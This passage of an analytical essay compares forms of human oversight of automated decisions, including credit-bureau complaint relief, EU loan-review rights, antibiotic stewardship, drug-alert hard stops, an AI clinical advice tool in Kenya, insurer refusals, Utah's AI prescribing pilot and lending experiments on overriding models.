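| TransUnion | One suit dropped in February, settlement talks on another matter ended | About half its earlier rate by October |
| Equifax | Under a consent order from January | No similar fall |

Under a consent order, which is a legally binding settlement, Equifax paid $15 million and agreed to improve how it handles disputes. It had about a year to make many of the changes, with five more years of compliance. The order did not specifically mention complaints made through the CFPB.

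Relief fell at the two companies without a binding order and held up at the company with one. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the threat of enforcement kept relief high. But three companies are a very small sample, the CFPB did not choose Equifax at random, and the pattern has at least two other possible explanations.

### Did bad complaints cause the fall?

The credit bureaus blame the complaints, saying that many come from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries on their reports, including accurate ones. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints about all products in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. Credit or consumer reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. The CFPB says the likely causes of the increase include third parties, social media advice, AI tools, more people using the complaint system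 and people returning to it.

In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers* (2026), the fraud blogger Frank McKenna compared 3.8 million published complaint texts with one another, in an analysis he prepared with an AI model. In 2025, 59.3% of the texts were word-for-word copies of at least one other complaint. Some included instructions the sender had forgotten to delete, such as "Add your name here", and 103 still had a chatbot's opening line.

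The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disputes the credit bureaus' account, citing the CFPB's 2024 finding that only about 3% of credit reporting complaints had been flagged as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party (NCLC, 2026). The two percentages measure different things, and neither measures how many complaints deserved a correction. A person can copy a letter from TikTok about a genuine mistake, as McKenna acknowledges, and a credit repair firm can send an invented complaint without anyone flagging it.

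Growth in bad complaints, however, could not have produced the fall on its own. Suppose Experian's complaints doubled, as complaints to the CFPB did overall, and every additional one was worthless. If Experian had kept granting relief to the same number of people, its relief rate would have fallen from about 20% to about 10%. Complaints would have had to grow about twentyfold to bring the rate below 1% this way, so Experian must have changed how it responded.

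The same calculation is more favorable to TransUnion, since its relief rate would halve if complaints doubled and the number that ended in relief stayed the same. But Equifax faced the same surge, and consumers often send one letter to all three companies. TransUnion also told ProPublica that it had changed how it handles third-party complaints and now sends those without enough documentation to an internal channel.

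McKenna found that complaints copied from widely used templates had ended in non-monetary relief 45.8% of the time, compared with 20.6% for other complaints. If companies had kept treating each kind of complaint the same way, a larger share of copied complaints should have raised the relief rate. McKenna's comparison pools different companies and years, so some of the gap may reflect which companies received the complaints.

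### Did the companies only change their labels?

The second explanation is that Experian and TransUnion still corrected mistakes but recorded the corrections differently. TransUnion may fix some errors through its internal channel, but how often it does so is not public. Companies also choose their own labels for closed complaints. The CFPB found that these labels were generally accurate, and that the most common error was recording a case as closed with an explanation when the consumer had received relief.

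The CFPB's public database also leaves out complaints that companies return to the agency because they suspect fraud. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints for this reason in 2025, and one large credit bureau, which the CFPB does not name, accounted for more than 90% of them.

If that credit bureau was Equifax, some of its apparent steadiness could come from removing doubtful complaints from the count. The three bureaus received about 5.1 million complaints, or 1.7 million each if the split was even. Removing more than 420,000 unsuccessful complaints from 1.7 million would raise the published relief rate by about a third, for example from 45% to 60%. If the bureau was Experian, its true relief rate would be even lower than the published one.

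Labels might therefore explain part of the difference between the companies, but labelling would have to have changed enormously to explain all of Experian's fall. One consumer's experience also suggests that the difference was real. ProPublica found a Texan who complained about a fraudulent account and got relief from Equifax but not from the other two. Systematically comparing how all three companies handle the same person's complaint would largely remove the effect of who complained.

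### How well does enforcement explain it?

Experian fits the enforcement explanation less well than the table suggests, because the CFPB was still suing it. The law firm Goodwin notes that the CFPB kept this case going while it dropped six others that alleged violations of credit reporting law. If a credible threat of enforcement makes companies grant relief, a company being sued should have been especially careful. Experian may have expected the CFPB to drop its case too, or may have thought the court would look only at disputes made directly to the company, not complaints made through the CFPB. Or it may have decided that most complaints were illegitimate, as it told the regulator in a public letter that July.

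Even one month of relief at the 2024 rate would probably have pushed Experian's figure for all of 2025 above 1%, so Experian must have almost stopped granting relief on complaints that arrived in January, before Vought took over. But it could have answered those complaints as late as March, so it may still have been responding to the CFPB's retreat. TransUnion's rate fell later, in the summer, several months after the CFPB had dropped its suit.

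The loss of enforcement probably made it less risky for the companies to reject complaints, and the many copied letters gave them a reason to do so. The contrast with Equifax is evidence that a binding order about a company's general conduct can protect people even when nobody can order a correction in their own case. It is weaker evidence that the threat of an order protects them, because the company facing an active lawsuit gave the least relief.

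A high relief rate doesn't guarantee accurate credit reports. A credit bureau under pressure may find it easier to delete a disputed debt than to investigate it, much as Scottish health boards gave in to their ombudsman. If the debt was real, deleting it makes a correct record wrong and hides a risk from the next lender. Some of the relief before 2025 probably involved deleting real debts. But rejecting nearly every complaint also fails to separate valid complaints from invalid ones. If only 5% of the complaints to Experian were justified, a relief rate below 1% means that more than four in five people with justified complaints got no relief through the complaint system.

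Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had better evidence than most consumers who dispute their credit reports. Hers showed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband, and the loan's account manager had confirmed in writing that she was not responsible for it. She disputed the debt twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified it. When she sent another dispute by certified mail, TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three in January 2026. TransUnion settled shortly after ProPublica published her story (ProPublica, 2026), while Equifax and Experian continued to deny her claims in court. Her case shows that consumers can still enforce the law themselves, though few will sue over an error and even fewer will get press coverage.

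Later figures do not separate the three companies. The Consumer Federation of America compared all complaints from August 2025 to February 2026 with those from a similar period a year earlier, and found that the relief rate in Alabama had fallen from 49% to 35%. Nationally, the CFPB reports that companies closed 40% of 2025 credit reporting complaints with relief. If Experian received about a third of those complaints and gave almost no relief, the other companies must have given relief in more than half of theirs.

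Such differences will be harder to study in future. ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the CFPB announced it would stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words, saying they were a one-sided and unrepresentative sample. The copied letters partly support that reason, but without the texts, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is rejecting form letters or well-documented cases like Sheppard's. Enforcement has not recovered either. A Guardian analysis published that November found that the administration had almost entirely abandoned consumer protection lawsuits, according to Common Dreams' *Report Outlines How Trump CFPB Gave 'Corporate Pardons' to Companies* (2026).

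### A right to review in Europe

European courts have done more to improve explanations of credit decisions than to change the decisions. Under the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 of the GDPR covers credit agencies when lenders rely heavily on their scores. An applicant may therefore be able to challenge a score with the agency that calculated it instead of with a lender that cannot see the calculation.

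In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the phone contract case, the CJEU held in February 2025 that such a company could not properly explain its result by giving the woman a complicated formula. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

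This kind of explanation would help the woman with the repaid debt a great deal, because she would learn that the bank would have accepted her without the debt. But in both cases the CJEU was interpreting the law for a national court and did not order anyone to change a score or grant a contract.

The European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), goes further with its right to a review. Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal.

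The directive does not say whether the reviewer must be able to reverse the refusal. It is probably best read as requiring that somebody at the lender have that power, but not that they use it in the applicant's favour. A review would make little sense if nobody could change the decision afterwards. The directive also describes the explanation, hearing and review together as a right to "human intervention", which EU data-protection authorities already take to require someone with authority to change the outcome.

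Other parts of Article 18 affect what a reviewer can do. The lender must base its assessment on accurate information, which gives the woman a strong argument about her repaid debt. It may lend only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to repay, so a sympathetic reviewer can't grant the loan out of kindness. Once the lender has signed the agreement, it can't cancel the loan on the ground that it assessed her wrongly, unless she withheld or falsified information. Lenders therefore have a reason to prefer cautious reviewers, since wrongly upholding a refusal loses them a customer, while wrongly granting a loan commits them to it.

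The rules exclude mortgages and loans above €100,000, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023). An applicant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private bank, so her rights depend on whether her country has passed legislation to implement it. The rules apply from 20 November 2026, so it is too early to know how often a review will lead to a loan.

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, whose final decisions can bind lenders, offers the clearest contrast. But the share of complaints it upholds cannot fairly be compared with the American relief rates. The ombudsman mostly sees complaints the lender has already had a chance to settle, and its staff examine each one, whereas the CFPB passes on millions of complaints without judging them. A fairer test would follow similar refused applicants under both systems and count how many had the mistake corrected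 and how many eventually got a loan.

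## Medicine: advice, audit and required approval compared

In the 2010s, researchers in hospitals ran the kind of comparison that is missing for lenders and platforms. The same medical teams worked both with reviewers whose approval was required for a prescription and with reviewers who could only comment on it.

The prescriptions were for antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe these drugs needlessly or choose a stronger one than the infection requires, and overuse makes resistant bacteria more common. Many hospitals therefore have a stewardship team, usually pharmacists and infection specialists, that checks doctors' prescriptions.

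### Antibiotics: approval beforehand or advice afterwards

Under prior approval, a doctor needs the stewardship team's permission before the patient gets the drug, so the team holds a veto. Under later review, the doctor can start the drug without permission. The team reviews the case two or three days later and recommends a change, which the doctor may decline.

Pranita Tamma of Johns Hopkins and colleagues compared prior approval of antibiotics with post-prescription review in *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention?* (2017). According to Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016), two medical teams worked under prior approval and two under later review, and they swapped after four months. Each arrangement covered about 2,700 patients, just over a quarter of whom received antibiotics. At least two infection specialists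 judged whether the treatment was appropriate.

| | Prior approval | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment against guidelines, day 1 | 34% | 41% |
| Treatment against guidelines, day 3 | 57% | 36% |
| Median days of antibiotics per 1,000 patient-days | 8 | 6 |

Prior approval did better on the first day, when it kept some poor choices from reaching patients, but much worse by the third day. One likely reason is that laboratory results had come in by then, and prior approval did not require anyone to look at the case again. Length of stay and deaths in hospital did not differ.

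Much of the gap may come from differences other than who had the final say. Buckel (2017), in *The State of Stewardship Research*, shows that a pharmacist or a trainee infection specialist handled the approvals, while two members of the stewardship team met the doctors in person every weekday to give advice. The advisers therefore came later and knew more, and they might have done better still if they could also have ordered the change. Tamma and colleagues favoured using both methods, giving priority to later review in hospitals that lack the resources for both.

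Anderson, Watson and colleagues planned a similar comparison at four hospitals in North Carolina, reported in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (2019). The hospitals refused strict prior approval because their leaders believed doctors did not want restrictions. The researchers settled for a version in which a pharmacist had to approve the drug after the first dose.

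The approval requirement was a weak veto in practice. Prescribers still followed none of the pharmacist's recommendation in 21% of cases, compared with 31% when it came as advice about three days into treatment. But pharmacists found more to correct in the later reviews, where they judged 41% of prescriptions inappropriate, compared with 20% in the earlier ones. They also had culture results about twice as often at that later stage. Lower compliance with the later advice and the higher rate of problems roughly cancelled out, so under both arrangements about one review in five led to a recommendation that the prescriber followed in full.

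Of the 80 doctors who answered a survey question about avoiding review, 25 said they had at least once chosen an antibiotic outside the study to avoid dealing with the pharmacist. This was at least as common when the pharmacist could only advise, so people can start working around a reviewer even when she has no veto.

Doctors accept advice more readily in some places than in others. *The Impact of a Post-Prescription Review and Feedback Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* reports that doctors at a Lebanese hospital accepted 88.5% of the advice they were given, and that antibiotic use fell. By contrast, *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, a randomised trial covering 21,842 admissions at ten hospitals, found that advice given at discharge did not reduce the antibiotics prescribed then overall, though prescribing improved for patients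 with uncomplicated infections.

The largest body of evidence is a Cochrane systematic review by Davey, Marwick and colleagues (2017), *Interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices for hospital inpatients*, which covers 221 studies, 58 of them randomised. The reviewers separated restrictive measures, such as required approval and automatic stop orders, from enabling ones, such as education, guidelines and feedback. According to *What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship*, both kinds were independently associated with better compliance with prescribing policy. Davey and colleagues found that restrictive measures worked better when combined with enabling ones.

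The programmes shortened antibiotic treatment from eleven days to about nine, and the risk of death was 11% with or without them. *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients suffering from infections* repeats these figures and highlights the review's warning that restriction may delay treatment a patient needs and may damage trust between infection specialists and ward doctors.

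The antibiotic studies don't support the view that advice achieves nothing without a veto. But a veto can help, since prior approval produced better treatment on the first day, which matters most to a patient with a fast-moving infection.

All of this concerns people reviewing people. A doctor who hears the same criticism every week may change her habits, whereas software changes only when its developer changes it. We can probably learn little about AI from the acceptance rates, because they reflect how doctors treat their colleagues. The lesson about timing should apply better to AI, because a reviewer who has the laboratory results knows more than one who doesn't, whether a person or an AI wrote the prescription.

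Tamma later questioned both methods, arguing with Jenkins in *Thinking Beyond the “Core” Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions* (2021) that these methods make the stewardship team responsible for good prescribing when the prescriber should be. People who would rather have a bank fix its software than hire more loan reviewers make much the same argument.

### Computer alerts and hard stops

In most hospitals, software also reviews prescriptions. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact dangerously, the software shows a warning, which she can usually dismiss. She can't dismiss a "hard stop", which gives the software a veto over her decision. This is the reverse of a loan officer checking software.

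Doctors dismiss most of the warnings they are allowed to dismiss. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found dismissal rates between 49% and 96%. Many of these dismissals are justified. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Prescribers overrode 53% of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

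If that sample was typical, prescribers were right to override about 28% of all the alerts and wrong to override about 25%. Making every alert a hard stop would therefore have blocked slightly more good orders than bad ones.

Brian Strom and colleagues chose a more promising target for an alert in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia teaching hospitals to software that blocked the combination or to a control group. They counted a case as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

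Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the 194 hard stops, compared with 14% of the 148 equivalent events in the control group. The stop was only "nearly" hard, so clinicians could still reorder, but it changed behaviour far more than ordinary warnings do.

The researchers ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. Across 194 alerts, the hard stop led clinicians to drop about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate. Most of those 85 patients probably wouldn't have bled anyway, and the trial was too small to count the bleeds it prevented, so we don't know whether the hard stop did more good than harm. The trial does show that even a well-founded rule can block treatment a patient needs, and that a machine with a veto needs a quick way for someone to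 overrule it.

A more insistent warning is not a substitute. In a companion trial published the same year, Strom's group tested an alert that clinicians had to answer before they could order warfarin together with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of these alerts and 28% of the ordinary passive ones.

Better-targeted advice can work, though. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, Gohil and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that appeared only when a pneumonia patient had a low estimated risk of resistant infection. The prompts recommended a standard antibiotic, but doctors could ignore the recommendation. Together with education and feedback, the prompts cut the use of broader antibiotics by about 28% across 59 hospitals. Unlike a general warning, they gave doctors information about the individual patient that the doctors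 could not easily have worked out themselves.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a tool built on a language model, gives much broader advice. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses it to check clinicians' notes, tests, diagnoses and treatments during the visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one means advice the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician until she acknowledges it, but she can then proceed without changing anything, so the tool cannot override her decision.

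*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians the AI tool. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

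Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so errors remained very common. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no follow-up data for about 60% of patients. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

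In the first weeks, the clinicians mostly ignored the advice. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound.

They then worked on getting clinicians to act on the alerts. The engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, because advice had been arriving after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and showed them real cases in which an alert had helped. Managers told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. Some clinicians also had to start writing up visits before the patient left to collect the medicine.

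The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The tool reduced treatment errors by only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and by 13% after that. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts improved for a while and then got worse again. So the advice worked without a veto, but Penda had to make an organized effort to get clinicians to heed it, and a hospital that only installed the software might see little benefit.

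Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and hardly changed in the other group. Clinicians might learn the same things from a hard stop, but those who only learn how to get past it will not improve.

The study also suggests what would happen if AI Consult could block decisions. The physicians found an error in 68% of treatments still marked red at the end of a visit, but in only 46% of diagnoses still marked red, so a veto on those diagnoses would have blocked more acceptable ones than mistaken ones. This estimate is rough because clinicians with the tool had already fixed some of the problems it raised, and the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which Penda used. But the tool's usefulness as an adviser is not evidence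 that it was accurate enough to be given a veto.

### Insurers' refusals and the doctor who signs them

American health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for, and a clinician signs the refusals. Many treatments need the insurer's prior authorisation. In 2023, the private Medicare Advantage plans that cover many older Americans refused 3.2 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), a report by the health policy research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the plans at least partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed.

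So about 12 of every 100 refusals were appealed, and about 10 were reversed. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 82% is not the insurers' error rate. In a 2022 report, the health department's inspector general examined a sample of 2019 refusals, appealed or not, and found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends new documents, so these figures do not show that appeals catch ten mistakes out of thirteen.

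A reversal can also come too late to undo the harm. In AJMC's *Treatment Delays, Denials More Common in Prescriptions Initially Rejected* (2026), insurers eventually approved 54% of 205,896 prescriptions they had first rejected for lack of authorisation, but only 7% on the same day. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) links even a one- to three-week delay in starting recommended cancer treatment to worse control of the disease and lower survival.

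Lawmakers have mostly responded with rules about who must decide. Medicare's rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field, not an AI tool, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Under such rules, software can approve a request by itself but can't refuse one, so the clinician can veto only refusals. That is sensible if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment.

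The clinician who signs off on an insurer's refusal usually works for the insurer, and may barely look at the case. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that over two months Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment. Whether or not it was AI, doctors signed the refusals, so a rule that only a doctor may refuse a claim would have changed nothing unless it also required the doctor to read the file.

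Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth make a similar complaint about a more ambitious tool. They allege that the company used nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, to end payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. They say that more than 90% of the refusals were reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and a judge let part of the case proceed in February 2025. If the plaintiffs are right, appeals were a highly effective way to override refusals but did almost nothing for most patients, because so few appealed.

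If a Medicare plan upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent body whose decision binds the plan. But the patient or her doctor must make the first appeal. Sending a random sample of unappealed refusals to the same body would show how many mistaken refusals go unappealed.

### From approval to sampling in Utah

Utah is trying several forms of oversight in turn on one AI system. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had cleared the company Nolla Health to let its software write new acne prescriptions. The software can prescribe only preapproved creams and gels, and only to adults without severe acne.

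ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the software prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

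The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes general requirements for such pilots that are stricter in some respects and looser in others. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after physicians have agreed with the software at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stop. Reviews then become weekly, followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

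On either account, the physician's role changes from required approval to audit. The change matters less for acne cream than for an injection. A patient uses the cream for weeks, so a physician who finds a mistake the next day can still tell the patient to stop. But by the time of a monthly audit, most of the harm or benefit will have happened.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations, but agreement is an imperfect test for moving on because it doesn't establish accuracy. A physician who sees the software's choice first may simply accept it, as doctors in several experiments did even when the AI was wrong. The test would be more informative if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the software's recommendation.

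The patient numbers are also small for detecting rare harm. If there are no serious errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 600 patients, it could still be as high as about 0.5%. That may be low enough for mild creams but would not be for drugs that can kill.

Sampling will miss some faults as well. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets 10 of them wrong. An audit of a random 10% has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the auditor recognises 60% of the errors she looks at, her chance of noticing at least one falls to about 46%. Monthly audits would probably reveal a fault that lasted several months, but many patients would have had the wrong treatment by then.

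Utah has other safeguards that don't depend on the sample. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. The company must report a serious failure within 24 hours, which pauses the software's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review. The state can also end a pilot at any time. The powers to pause and end prescribing act on the whole system, as Green wanted, but somebody has to notice the failure first.

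An earlier pilot suggests that the state does adjust its terms. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and it originally needed 250 reviewed renewals in total before the software could act alone. The state has since removed two drugs from the list and now requires 250 reviewed renewals in each group of drugs. After that, reviewers randomly sample about 10% of renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Utah's medical board, which licenses physicians, had raised concerns about supervision of the prescribing pilots, but it's unclear whether those concerns led to the changes. The board's role here is advisory, while the agency that regulates the profession must sign each agreement and can refuse.

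### How a trial could compare the powers

Utah's pilot will not show which form of oversight works best, because its stages run one after another. If errors rise after the first stage, the cause could be the end of required approval, an update to the software or a different mix of patients.

A trial could compare the arrangements directly and separate the timing of review from the reviewer's power, which the antibiotic studies mixed together. It could randomly assign an AI prescriber's patients to five groups. In two groups, a physician would review each prescription before it went out, and in another two, a day later. Within each pair, the physician's objection would bind the company in one group, while the company's medical staff could decline it in the other. The fifth group would have only a monthly audit. The same physicians would review cases in the first four groups, with the same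 information and the same time per case.

A separate panel, not told which group each case came from, would then judge the AI's original choice, the physician's objection and the treatment the patient received. From these judgments, the researchers could calculate each arrangement's catch rate, its false-alarm rate, and how often sound and mistaken objections were followed. They would also need to record delays, since delays ended Strom's trial, and patients' health, since better-looking records may not mean healthier patients.

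Such a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group, or more than 11,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 2% to 1%. To detect a fall in milder mistakes from 10% to 5%, about 430 per group would be enough. Utah could run a much cheaper test by keeping a random tenth of patients under required approval after the first stage. If the physicians reviewing that tenth found almost nothing to correct, but caught the errors that researchers had planted in made-up cases, the state would have a good reason to stop requiring approval for the rest.

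## Does the final say improve decisions, and do explanations help?

A person who can overrule a machine improves its decisions only if she picks the right ones to overrule. Researchers can test this by giving some people more freedom than others to depart from an algorithm and checking how their decisions turn out. Lending suits such tests well because researchers can see whether a borrower who gets credit pays on time.

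### Lenders who could adjust the model

The experiment closest to the loan example began in November 2018. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, which uses a neural network to predict whether businesses will pay on time. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. For each customer, Credit2B recommended a credit line, the most the customer should owe. Half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider set to the recommended figure, which they could move up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw the same recommendations without a slider.

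Lenders without the slider could still depart from the model's recommendation. On average, the credit suppliers gave differed from the recommended line by 62%, although some employers allowed no departures and others required a senior manager's approval. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less. Costello and colleagues also couldn't see who had moved the slider, so they inferred its use from the amounts lent.

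The gap between recommended and actual credit grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. Their total lending did not change. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores.

Those choices improved repayment. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more for lenders with the slider than for the others, and fewer of their debts went to collection agencies. But the improvement came almost entirely from private companies that had no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Lenders with the slider did no better than the others with listed companies or with private ones that used social media.

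A supplier may well know things about an obscure customer that aren't in any database, because it takes the customer's orders and sometimes visits its premises. Lenders were more likely to have written a comment about the customer in their records when they departed furthest from the model. One comment recorded a customer's promise to pay eventually, since the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

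The slider made payment worse among customers who bought from an unusually large number of suppliers, where lenders had to compete. The same group of lenders also saw orders grow 68% more than the control group did. The order figures are totals for each lender, so it is unclear whether the extra orders came from the customers they were competing for. If they did, the lenders may have knowingly accepted some late payment in return for sales. The model predicts only late payment. Judged on late payment alone, these were bad overrides, but they may have been reasonable if sales are counted too.

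The experiment was short, and Costello and colleagues did not register in advance the groups of borrowers they would compare, which makes a chance finding more likely. But they based the groups on earlier theory, which predicts that personal relationships matter most where public information is scarce. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Replacing people and assisting them

An experiment on car loans seems to be evidence against giving humans the final say. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to either human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and 6.8% fewer of them ended in default.

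These results are compatible because the two experiments measured different things. Jansen and colleagues compared people deciding by themselves with full automation, so a lender can use their result to estimate what would happen if it replaced its underwriters. Costello and colleagues tested whether people who already have a model's recommendation do better when they have more freedom to depart from it. Someone who does worse than the model overall can still improve its results by changing a few decisions, as the doctors in the hypothetical hospital could have done if they had known when to overrule the software. The car-loan experiment also didn't measure how the underwriters would have done if they had seen the algorithm's answer first.

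Studies seem to conflict on whether people help with difficult cases. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but fell well behind on risky and complex ones. In Costello's experiment, people helped most with the borrowers who were hardest to assess. The results probably differ because these borrowers were hard to assess for different reasons. A complex application contains a lot of data, and machines are good at combining it. An obscure company has left little data, so a supplier who has dealt with it can add useful information.

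The algorithm's lead in car loans was also larger at cut-off points where underwriters had more reason to put their own interests ahead of the lender's. Similarly, the slider produced poor results among customers whom several suppliers wanted. In both cases, the decision-makers may have cared about winning business as well as getting paid.

### What loan officers add and take away

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers can overrule its AI completely. The AI examines more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve an application, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who speaks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company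 brought officers back after regulators capped its interest rates and competition pushed it towards a wider range of customers.

Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that the company approved in 2024. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan (about $1,800), compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. But the officers also approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average. Profit was only about 9% higher, so they earned less per yuan of credit. The calculation values future payments using the rate at which banks lend to one another, and the officers' advantage would shrink if the company's funding cost more than that.

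The figure for the AI also assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default under the AI's loan terms. On that assumption, the officers added profit worth about 0.2% of the money lent but reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. An average this close to zero is weak support for giving officers the final say on everything, and the differences between loans are more useful evidence.

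Officers added more value when their notes recorded something the data would not have included, such as a family willing to support the borrower, a good explanation for a lawsuit, or a recommendation from an existing client. Such notes were associated with extra profit of roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the loan, depending on the measure.

Officers did worse when their own interests affected their decisions. They lost money when the borrower came from their home town and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. These conditions cost between 0.6% and 1% of the loan. Officers also did worse on complicated applications, at the busiest times of day and on the working days around national holidays. One told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". Officers' decisions also tended to be less profitable when they asked applicants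 for hard data that the AI had already processed.

In July 2024 the company began to judge its officers explicitly on how well their loans performed. This was a sensible incentive, but it fixed only some of the ways officers misused the final say. Information from the conversations became more valuable, and conflicts of interest did less damage. Fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage, perhaps because officers who would have to answer for bad loans became keener to trust their own judgement.

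### When both have the same facts

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank to advise customers on whether to invest in personal loans. The bankers had the final say but saw only the seven facts about each loan that the AI had used, such as its size and the borrower's income and occupation. Each banker judged ten loans, saw the AI's risk estimate and then gave final advice. Bankers earned money when their final advice proved correct.

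The bankers' final advice differed from the AI's in about 81 of 270 cases (30%). On average, it was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Because the advice was simply to invest or not, each change either corrected a mistake or made one. The averages imply that the bankers corrected roughly 37 mistakes and made roughly 45 new ones, so choosing at random which advice to change would have worked about as well.

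With only 27 bankers, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two. The bankers also spent about a minute on each loan and never met the borrower, so the result doesn't show that bankers are bad at their jobs.

Yang and colleagues then passed the advice on to customers, who could invest money the experiment provided. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had helped produce it, especially for riskier loans. In a separate online experiment, the researchers traced this to emotional trust and found no sign that people expected the advice to be more accurate. Following the advice left customers better off in this case, but a banker's involvement could also make bad advice more persuasive. This gives some support to Green's worry that human oversight makes an algorithm acceptable without making it safer.

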